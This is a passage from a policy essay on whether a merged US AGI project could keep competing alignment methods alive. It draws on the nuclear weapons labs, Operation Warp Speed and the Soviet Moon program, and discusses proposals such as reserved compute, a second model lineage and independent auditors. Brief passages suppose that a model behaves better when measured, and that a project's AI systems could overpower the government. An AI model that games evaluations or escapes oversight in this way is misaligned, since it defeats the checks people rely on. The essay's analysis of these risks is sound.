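After the war, Los Alamos was the only American laboratory that designed nuclear weapons. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, the physicist Edward Teller campaigned for a faster hydrogen bomb program and a second laboratory. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, resisted a second laboratory for some time. Its chairman, Gordon Dean, and Oppenheimer, then one of its advisers, led the opposition. In the traditional account, the commission was complacent and wanted to protect Los Alamos. Barton Hacker (1993), in *Creating the Nuclear Weapons Laboratory at Livermore*, calls that account partisan and incomplete, though he was Livermore's historian.

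Hacker gives part of the credit to another project that failed. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the University of California's Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley, had persuaded the commission to pay for a giant particle accelerator to make bomb material. Construction began in 1950 on a former naval air station at Livermore, 40 miles away. The machine never ran without trouble, and new uranium deposits in Colorado reduced the need for it, so the commission canceled the program in August 1952. But the government still owned the site, and some young Berkeley physicists had used it to prepare an experiment for a nuclear test in May 1951. The experiment worked perfectly. So when Teller's Air Force allies increased the pressure early in 1952, the commission could choose a modest plan with a site and staff already available. Dean and Oppenheimer both later testified that this helped change their minds.

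The Livermore laboratory opened in September 1952 with 123 employees and a $600,000 budget, mainly to help Los Alamos with hydrogen bomb tests. Its inexperienced designers tried ideas that Los Alamos had passed over. The bombs they tested in 1953 and 1954 performed so badly that some observers mocked them as "fizzles". But the laboratory kept growing, and by September 1954 it had well over a thousand employees and a $14 million budget. Its designs began to succeed in 1955. If the Atomic Energy Commission had judged Livermore on its first two years of tests, it might well have closed it.

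The nuclear weapons laboratories at Livermore and Los Alamos took different approaches under a shared owner because that owner also wanted them to differ. According to the history in the National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015), Livermore's charter called for designs that differed from those at Los Alamos and competed with them, partly to reduce the risk that a single group of designers would share the same blind spots. The NNSA, or National Nuclear Security Administration, now oversees the laboratories. *Warhead politics*, an MIT thesis on the two laboratories, adds other reasons why they approached almost identical missions differently, including Congress's support for competition and an informal rule against duplicating each other's work.

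The two laboratories held more than 50 formal design competitions during the Cold War. According to the National Academies, the competition produced warheads small and light enough for submarine missiles, and later improved their safety. It also exposed at least one bad idea, an x-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion, which Livermore worked on for years and Los Alamos showed to be infeasible. The committee strongly endorsed competition because of these successes. But it relied on its members' experience and on conversations with laboratory experts, which means many of its witnesses had reasons to think well of the system. It also couldn't know what Los Alamos would have achieved alone with the money spent on both laboratories.

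### Checking warheads that nobody may explode

The United States carried out 1,032 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992. The National Academies call such a test "in some sense the ultimate 'peer review'" of a design, because it shows whether the bomb performs as its designers predicted. Since the government stopped testing in 1992, the laboratories have had to judge without test explosions whether aging and altered warheads still work.

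Los Alamos and Livermore check each other's work. They simulate the same warhead with different software and different physical models, including different descriptions of how plutonium behaves under pressure. If they get similar results, both laboratories tend to trust them. If the results differ, they look for the reason and learn how to model the weapon better. Under a program that began in 2008, each laboratory's director can have a team at the other laboratory assess the weapons he is responsible for. The team uses its own tools and reports directly to him.

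The National Academies found peer review at the laboratories "healthy and robust" and recommended that Los Alamos and Livermore keep independent design teams that use different methods. They also reported some observers' warning that the laboratories may be growing too similar, explaining that staff often move between them and the government encourages them to share software. If both laboratories used the same software, their results could agree because both contained the same mistake. The frontier AI labs face the same problem when they hire each other's researchers and use similar models as judges.

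The weapons program also includes a laboratory without a full rival, Sandia National Laboratories. Sandia makes the non-nuclear parts of every warhead, such as the radar and the firing system, and no other American organization has the same range of expertise. The National Academies found that outside experts only occasionally took part in Sandia's component reviews, even though Sandia's own guidance called for broad outside participation. Sandia can test most of its parts, so it depends less on review than the other two laboratories. But its case suggests that a merged project would have trouble finding outside reviewers with enough expertise, even if it wanted them.

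Washington Monthly reported that some members of a task force on the weapons complex privately favored combining Los Alamos and Livermore, which would almost certainly have meant closing Livermore. A merger would have saved the government money and left it fewer sites to guard. People who want to merge the AI labs for security reasons make a similar case.

### Six vaccines and one target

Through Operation Warp Speed, launched in May 2020, the US government supported or ordered Covid-19 vaccines from six companies or partnerships, two for each of three technologies, without merging the developers. It also paid companies to make doses before their trials had finished, knowing that it might have to throw some of them away.

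An mRNA vaccine carries genetic instructions that the body's cells use to make a viral protein. A viral-vector vaccine delivers the instructions inside a harmless virus, and a protein vaccine contains the protein itself. In early 2020, no company had brought an mRNA vaccine to market, so someone who had to choose one technology then might reasonably have chosen another.

| Technology | Developer | Result in the United States |
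|---|---|---|
| mRNA | Pfizer and BioNTech | Authorization in December 2020; about 95% effective in its trial |
| mRNA | Moderna | Authorization in December 2020; about 94% effective |
| Viral vector | Johnson & Johnson | Authorization in February 2021; about 66% effective; restrictions in 2022 because of rare blood clots |
| Viral vector | AstraZeneca and Oxford | No authorization, though many other countries used it |
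| Protein | Novavax | Authorization in July 2022, after manufacturing delays; about 90% effective |
| Protein | Sanofi and GSK | No authorization; a weak response in older adults delayed it in December 2020 |

The trials tested the vaccines at different times and against different variants of the virus, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. Merck, which used viruses that could still reproduce, gave up on both of its vaccines in January 2021.

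Backing two developers for each technology proved useful, because in two of the three pairs only one vaccine reached American patients. If the government had backed only viral vectors and proteins, the country would have had no vaccine until late February 2021, and then only one, which was less effective than the mRNA vaccines.

But all six vaccines trained the immune system to recognize the same target, the spike protein on the surface of the virus. If the spike had been a bad target, all six would probably have failed together. Earlier work on related viruses had given researchers good reason to choose the spike, and they turned out to be right. Alignment researchers have less reason to trust the assumptions their methods share.

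### Rival designers in the race to the Moon

The Soviet Moon program had plenty of variety and still failed. No single agency like NASA ran it. Design bureaus, each under a powerful chief designer, competed for the favor of political leaders and military officials. In August 1964 the government assigned a Moon landing to Sergei Korolev's bureau and a flight around the Moon to Vladimir Chelomei's. Chelomei, who employed the son of the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, also promoted his own giant rocket for a landing. After Khrushchev fell from power that October, officials gave Korolev's bureau a large part of Chelomei's task.

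A personal feud between Korolev and Valentin Glushko, the country's leading designer of rocket engines, made things worse. Glushko wanted the Moon rocket to burn toxic propellants that could be stored at ordinary temperatures, while Korolev insisted on kerosene and liquid oxygen. Glushko refused to build the large engines that Korolev needed, so Korolev turned to Nikolai Kuznetsov, whose bureau had mostly made aircraft engines. Kuznetsov's engines were much smaller, and the first stage of the rocket, the N1, needed 30 of them. Engineers never test-fired the complete first stage on the ground. The N1 failed on all four of its flights between 1969 and 1972, and the government halted the program in 1974.

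The Soviet Union also fell behind because it committed itself to a Moon landing three years after the United States, spent much less, and lost Korolev, who died in 1966. But the competition did not work as Nelson had recommended. Officials paid for competing plans long after the cheap early stage, changed their minds when their patrons changed, and let a dispute between Korolev and Glushko keep Glushko, the best engine builder, off the main rocket. No one in the Soviet program seems to have had both the authority and the will to make Glushko work for Korolev, whereas Oppenheimer could move people from the gun design to implosion in two weeks.

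A milder version of the problem appeared at the American weapons laboratories. In the 2000s, teams from Los Alamos and Livermore, each working with part of Sandia, competed to design the Reliable Replacement Warhead, which was meant to need no nuclear test. The National Academies found that both teams produced innovative designs but that the contest left "deep resentments". It blamed the way officials ran the contest, which gave the teams no chance to criticize each other's ideas, or to answer criticism, before presenting their final designs to the government. Competition between teams in a merged AI project could cause similar resentment, especially if the losers expected to have their models deleted.

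### Stopping a method without a decisive test

Most of these projects could eventually find out whether a method had worked. At Trinity, the implosion bomb exploded with the force of about 20,000 tons of TNT. In Moderna's trial of about 30,000 people, 185 of those who received a placebo fell ill with Covid-19, compared with 11 of those who received the vaccine. Results like these let a manager continue one method and stop another without relying on anyone's reputation. But even a good trial can miss a rare danger. The clotting disorder linked to the Johnson & Johnson vaccine became clear only after millions of people had received it.

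An alignment method may pass every test and fail later, when the model is more capable or has learned what its testers are looking for. Unlike plutonium, a model might behave better when someone is measuring it.

Suppose the prototype test in Nelson's example were right only 75% of the time, for good and poor designs alike. With delay still costing $1 million a month, a second prototype would save an average of $9.6 million, half as much as with a perfect test. Since it costs $10 million, it would no longer be worth building. A manager who thinks only about expected cost could conclude that there is little point in paying for several alignment methods if nobody can tell which is best.

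That conclusion would be a mistake for alignment, for two reasons. In Nelson's example, even a poor design eventually becomes a working aircraft, so a bad choice wastes only time and money. A bad choice of alignment method could cause a catastrophe, so it is much more valuable to keep alternatives. A project can also use several alignment methods on one model, whereas the Air Force could not combine two airframes. A project that cannot identify the best method should probably keep more methods for longer and spend more on better tests.

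The nuclear weapons laboratories since 1992 are the closest parallel, because they also have to judge a system without fully testing it. They have kept two teams with different tools and made them check each other's conclusions. But they can compare their simulations with records of more than a thousand nuclear tests, and they know much of the relevant physics. Alignment researchers have no such record for systems more capable than people, so if two teams agreed that a model was safe, they could not check that judgment against past results.

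Without a decisive test, the decision to stop a method depends more on who makes it. The head of a merged project might follow the advice of trusted colleagues, favor the method that slows the flagship model least, or side with whichever team argued best. Soviet officials had similar freedom in choosing between chief designers until the designers' rockets flew.

These cases also favor government projects because people study the Manhattan Project and Operation Warp Speed for their success. Scherer knew of no systematic evidence on how widely managers use parallel approaches, and projects that settled on one method too early may have left fewer histories. Only the Manhattan Project brought rival methods under one tightly managed organization. Livermore and Los Alamos remained separate institutions, and the vaccine makers separate companies. There is therefore fairly good evidence that a government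 can pay for variety, but much less evidence that variety would last in a project that had absorbed all its rivals into one staff.

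## How could a merged project keep independent bets?

The President and a few advisers would probably make any decision to merge the labs, and other officials would then work out the details. One reader of Hadshar and Davidson's note for Forethought concluded that people should spend less time arguing about whether to merge and more time designing a merger that would go well. The details could matter a great deal for alignment research, because a rule about who controls a team's computing power could determine whether anyone is still developing its method three years later.

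### Seven safety features

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse assumes the merger has happened and asks how to make it less dangerous. Her abstract mentions four priorities, but the text sets out three: the project should keep assessing how hard alignment is, stay willing to abandon the race to AGI if it can't win safely, and plan from the start for what comes after AGI. She then recommends seven safety features, based partly on expert interviews.

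| Feature | What the project would do | Effect on the variety of alignment methods |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Report dangerous capabilities quickly and give staff a protected way to dissent | Could help a team argue that closing its method is unsafe |
| Pause protocols | Let technical staff halt a training run, and require evidence of safety before each new stage | Allows time to try another method but does not supply one |
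| Board oversight | Give technical experts legal power to block training runs and uses of a model | Small, because the board's main powers concern models, not research budgets |
| Audit and risk monitoring | Have one team look for flaws in the alignment methods and another estimate the danger | Could expose a weakness in the favored method |
| Geopolitics division | Track rival countries and plan for crises | Small, though good intelligence could prevent needless haste |
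| Verification project | Develop ways to check that countries are obeying a treaty on AI | None directly |
| Automated research plan | Limit what AI researchers may do, and list safety agendas for them | Depends on how varied the list is |

Hastings-Woodhouse recommends one team for each research agenda, because nobody knows which agenda will succeed. The teams would meet regularly and could merge if one direction looked particularly promising. This recommendation appears in a short passage about the organizational chart. It is separate from the seven features, none of which requires the project to keep more than one alignment method.

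She does not guarantee the teams a budget or say how strong the evidence must be before they merge. Later she assigns the choice of safety agendas to the board, the safety teams, the project's leaders and the geopolitics division. A method could therefore lose support because officials who track China want faster results.

### Reserved computing power

The simplest protection would be to give each alignment team its own leader, a fixed share of the computing power and a term of several years. Someone with an unusual idea would then need to persuade any one of several team leaders instead of a single head of research. This would restore much of the independence lost by replacing several research directors with one.

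Reserving computing power for alignment teams leaves less for the flagship model. If development time depended only on computing power, reserving a fraction r would lengthen it by a fraction r / (1 − r). The table applies this formula to a program that would otherwise take 24 months.

| Share reserved | Increase in time | Added months |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 1.3 |
| 10% | 11% | 2.7 |
| 20% | 25% | 6.0 |
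| 30% | 43% | 10.3 |

The actual delays would probably be shorter, since staff and ideas also limit a project's speed. Still, a project with a nine-month lead over China might lose most of that lead by reserving 20%. The reserved share would be most at risk when the flagship was behind schedule. The project's director could quickly take it back unless a law or contract prevented this.

Commenters on Hadshar and Davidson's note argued about whether something similar had happened in fusion research. One said that supporters of the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped machine that confines hot gas with magnets, had persuaded the government to pay for ever larger tokamaks. By this account, they won most of the funding for about half a century, which stopped most work on other designs. Another commenter replied that fusion had needed better magnets and electronics. A third estimated that about half of today's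 fusion companies use other designs, many of which date from the 1960s. Nobody in the exchange could show that a neglected design would have worked, but if the first commenter is right, that is partly because nobody paid for the experiments that could have tested one.

### A second model lineage

Even with separate budgets, teams that all worked on the flagship model would be affected by the same flaws. If the project also trained a second family of models, the teams could compare the two and use one to check the other. But models from different companies already make many of the same mistakes, so the project would have to make the second family different on purpose, with different data, written principles and perhaps network design. It could also use the second family to try a method that needs its own training process, such as iterated amplification.

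Training a second lineage of models as large as the flagship would roughly double the cost of training. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) projects that the leading training run will cost $1.1 billion in 2026, $2.8 billion in 2027 and $6.6 billion in 2028. A second lineage trained with a tenth of the computing power might cost about $280 million in 2027, but researchers could be less sure that what they learned from it applied to the flagship.

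A second powerful lineage would also need its own safety reviews. Hastings-Woodhouse would require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The project would need one before pretraining, before later training, before anyone in the project uses the model, and before the model gets access to anything new. A supermajority of the board would have to approve each step. In Scher's terms, a second powerful lineage would also be a second draw from the urn, and the project could reduce the added risk by keeping that lineage weaker.

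A lineage could end without a formal decision to abandon it if whoever planned the next large training run left it out. The project could store the old weights cheaply, but within a few years researchers would learn little about the flagship from a model that nobody had updated.

### Judges who did not build the method

Researchers who have spent years on a method have a motive to believe it works, so a project could forbid teams from judging their own work. Los Alamos and Livermore already check each other's weapons. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes an internal audit team modeled on Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team, which tries to show how the company's alignment techniques could fail. A separate team would estimate the chance of a catastrophe at each checkpoint.

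Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the stakes justify separate staffs for measuring a risk and deciding what to do about it. In 1983, the National Research Council advised federal agencies to distinguish between these tasks, but it did not recommend separate staffs because it feared that they would stop talking to each other. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests weekly meetings to keep them in touch.

Hastings-Woodhouse also borrows a procedure from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors. A commission employee who disagrees with a technical decision can take the matter to a panel of three people, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, and can appeal its ruling. She would let a representative speak for the employee, who could then stay anonymous. She intends the procedure for safety concerns, so a team that wanted to save its method would have to argue that ending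 work on it made the whole project more dangerous.

Finding the judges would be difficult. Few people understand both AI and auditing, and in a merged project, most of the experts would have built one of the methods or worked for someone who had. Rival teams could judge each other, but they would be competing for the same computing power.

Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that the government's existing auditors have enough technical expertise, so she suggests a special inspector general for the project, with legal authority to demand its records. The project's director would also find it harder to ignore or reassign an inspector general than auditors who worked for him. The Defense Department's inspector general already reports to Congress twice a year, and the public sees those reports within 60 days, with any secrets removed. If the AGI project's reports had to list every alignment method it had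 stopped pursuing and why, Congress would at least find out while someone could still restart the work.

### A method in reserve

Dung and Mai recommend keeping some methods in reserve. Besides the papers on each method, the project would need a few researchers who understood it, some models they had trained with it, and an occasional trial at larger scale.

Suppose that if the main method fails, the project can switch to a prepared alternative in 6 months, while developing one from scratch would take 24. If keeping the alternative ready uses 5% of the computing power, it delays two years of work by about 1.3 months. It saves 18 months if the project needs it and it works. Even counting only time, the alternative is worth keeping ready if the chance of both is above about 7%. These numbers are invented, but the example suggests that a reserve can be worthwhile even when leaders are fairly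 confident in their main method.

A reserve would also make pauses more useful. Hastings-Woodhouse expects that the project will have to pause, because it may be able to train very advanced models before anyone can write a convincing safety case for them. Researchers with only one alignment method would spend the pause trying to repair it, but if they had a reserve, some of them could test a replacement on an existing model.

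But the better the main method seems to be doing, the more a reserve looks like waste. A budget office could cut it and see the savings immediately, but might not learn for years what the project had lost.

### Merging only part of the work

In Hadshar and Davidson's mixed design, private companies adapt models that a central project has pretrained and tested. The companies could still choose among RLHF, constitutional training and deliberative alignment, but they could not replace the standard model with Scientist AI.

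Alignment research might also be least varied for the most powerful systems. The companies would receive models close to the state of the art, while the central project kept the best ones. In one version of the design, the project would also train its own agents to do AI research. Those agents could be the most dangerous systems in the country, and only one organization would be aligning them.

To study a model's activations, the companies would need its weights as well as permission to adapt it. Elsewhere in their note, Hadshar and Davidson suggest that, to prevent one developer from gaining a decisive lead, the leader should have to sell other developers the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power as its best model. Effective computing power takes better algorithms into account. If the same rule applied to the central project, several companies could run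 interpretability research on fairly strong models. The government could cut off a company's supply of new models, but the company would keep its staff and the weights it had already bought.

In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the philosopher Will MacAskill describes an international version modeled on Intelsat, which countries set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. The United States and eight allies would found the project, which would hire one or more companies to build AGI. Members would ban any other training run above 10²⁷ operations unless the project approved it and could verify that the model would not learn to automate AI research. That limit is ten times the size at which President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked, required companies to report to the government, so researchers outside the project could still train fairly large models to test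 other alignment methods.

The number of contracts would matter most. MacAskill's project could keep two lineages if it hired two contractors, but with only one it would have the same problem as a national merger. Choosing a contractor is a major decision, which needs two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, so it could block a change but would need at least five other founders to make one. This rule would make it hard to drop a contractor, but also hard to hire a second one later. Members would also vote on limits for the principles that the AI must follow, such as a ban on loyalty to any one country, and those limits would apply to every contractor.

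MacAskill has since become more hesitant about the whole idea, partly because he now thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to solve alignment.

A merger could also happen through the stock market. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that investors around the world own the company or companies that build AGI, under government regulation. In the one-company version, that company could buy its competitors and merge them into its own program, while the government waived antitrust enforcement and perhaps restricted rivals' access to chips. Bostrom takes no position on whether one company would be better than several. With several, alignment research would be about as varied as it is now.

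The single company could close an acquired lab's research as freely as any other buyer can, and drug companies have often dropped projects that overlapped with their own. Shareholders might object, but some would have far more influence than others. In Bostrom's illustrative example, ordinary shares carry one vote and founders' shares carry 1,000. If founders held 1% of the shares and everyone else held ordinary shares, the founders would control 91% of the votes. The government could stop the company from training or releasing a dangerous model, but under Bostrom's plan it would promise not to nationalize the company. The government would therefore have no obvious way to make the company keep a method it didn't want.

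### Paying people outside

A government could also protect variety by funding researchers outside the merged project. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, runs a fund for outside researchers called the Alignment Project. It began with just over £15 million, according to the institute's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025). By February 2026 it had £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

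The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications for the first round, from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals and funded 60 projects in eight countries, or roughly one for every 13 applications. The average grant was about £450,000. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round. The whole fund is worth about $34 million, or 3% of the projected cost of the leading training run in 2026, so it can pay for many small bets but not for a frontier model.

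OpenAI's reasons for contributing resemble the case for variety. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* quotes the company as wanting work that would matter "even if today's dominant methods turn out not to scale". OpenAI also said that frontier labs are best placed to do research that needs large-scale computing and advanced models, while outsiders can pursue ideas that don't fit any lab's plans. The funded fields include game theory, cryptography and computational complexity, where researchers can often work without a frontier model. For example, someone could prove a theorem about debate without knowing the weights of the model it will be applied to.

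The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), another British public body, supports a different approach in its Safeguarded AI program. The teams listed in ARIA's *Funded projects* work on subjects such as formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a specification. These teams can also do much of their work without access to a secret American model.

Other outside research would suffer more from a secret merger. Interpretability researchers can practice on small open models, but they can't find out whether their tools work on the flagship model unless someone gives them access. Researchers testing whether a training method still works in a much larger model would need access too. A merged project could clear a few outsiders to run such tests, or release older models on a schedule. The Alignment Project, a British fund, already provides computing power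 along with its grants, but it couldn't order an American project to share weights.

If a merger put OpenAI and Anthropic under US government control, American officials would also decide whether to renew the two labs' contributions to the fund. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* lists both labs among the fund's supporters, along with Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI alone provides about a fifth of the total. The British government and the philanthropic funders could continue contributing without permission from Washington.

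A second frontier developer abroad is the bet that a merged American project would find hardest to cancel. Abecassis and colleagues want middle-sized AI powers to pool their chips, researchers and data and build frontier models together. They count 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from or working in countries other than the United States and China. But in October 2025 the other members of the G7 had only 7% as much AI computing power as the United States, so Abecassis and colleagues recommend betting on promising techniques that don't depend on matching American scale. Their group includes Yoshua Bengio, who proposed Scientist AI, and such a partnership might be more willing than a lab in a race to try a design like his. The partnership would also add another powerful system to contain if its alignment failed, and countries that joined MacAskill's project would have agreed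 not to build such a system without approval.

### Are rules easier to drop than rivals?

Most of these protections depend on someone keeping a promise. Hadshar and Davidson object that checks inside a single project would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", and ask what would stop the project from ignoring them once it became very powerful.

Competition also leads companies to break promises, as Hastings-Woodhouse points out. Anthropic's safety policy of October 2024 allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it. A single project could set one standard for when to pause, with no domestic rival to ignore it. Competition also doesn't help develop a method that no company wants.

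Rules are also harder to break when the body overseeing them has more power. In 1945 four physicists advised the committee considering how to use the atomic bomb, but nobody had to follow their advice. Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988. The Department of Energy must give it access and answer its recommendations, but can still reject them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can make binding rules. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give the AGI project's board binding authority over training runs and uses of models. Congress could also require the director to get the board's consent before closing an alignment team or deleting its models.

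Suppose a director has a 20% chance each year of wanting to close an unusual team. If he can act alone, the team has a 41% chance of lasting four years. If he needs the board's consent and gets it half the time, the chance rises to 66%. The improvement would be smaller if the President appointed both the director and the board members, and they shared the President's views.

Protection for independent research may last longer if powerful people would lose something by removing it. Bostrom makes this argument for relying on property rights, which he thinks may be more robust than new institutions invented for AGI. A merged project could apply this by keeping two of the former labs as separate institutions, each with its own site, staff and models. Closing one would then mean a fight with its employees, its suppliers and their members of Congress, whereas a program that was only a line in a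 budget would have fewer defenders. But the same people would also defend a lab whose methods had failed.

This doesn't fully answer Hadshar and Davidson. A project whose AI systems could overpower the government could ignore any law, and weaker companies might not be able to stop it either. But variety is most useful earlier, while researchers are still finding out which methods work. During those years the project would depend on Congress for money, other companies for chips, and researchers who could resign, so each would have some power to hold it to its rules. The more likely danger at that stage is a director who is behind schedule and wants the alignment teams' chips. He could simply take them unless the law protected the teams' share, in which case he would have to ask the board and explain himself to Congress.
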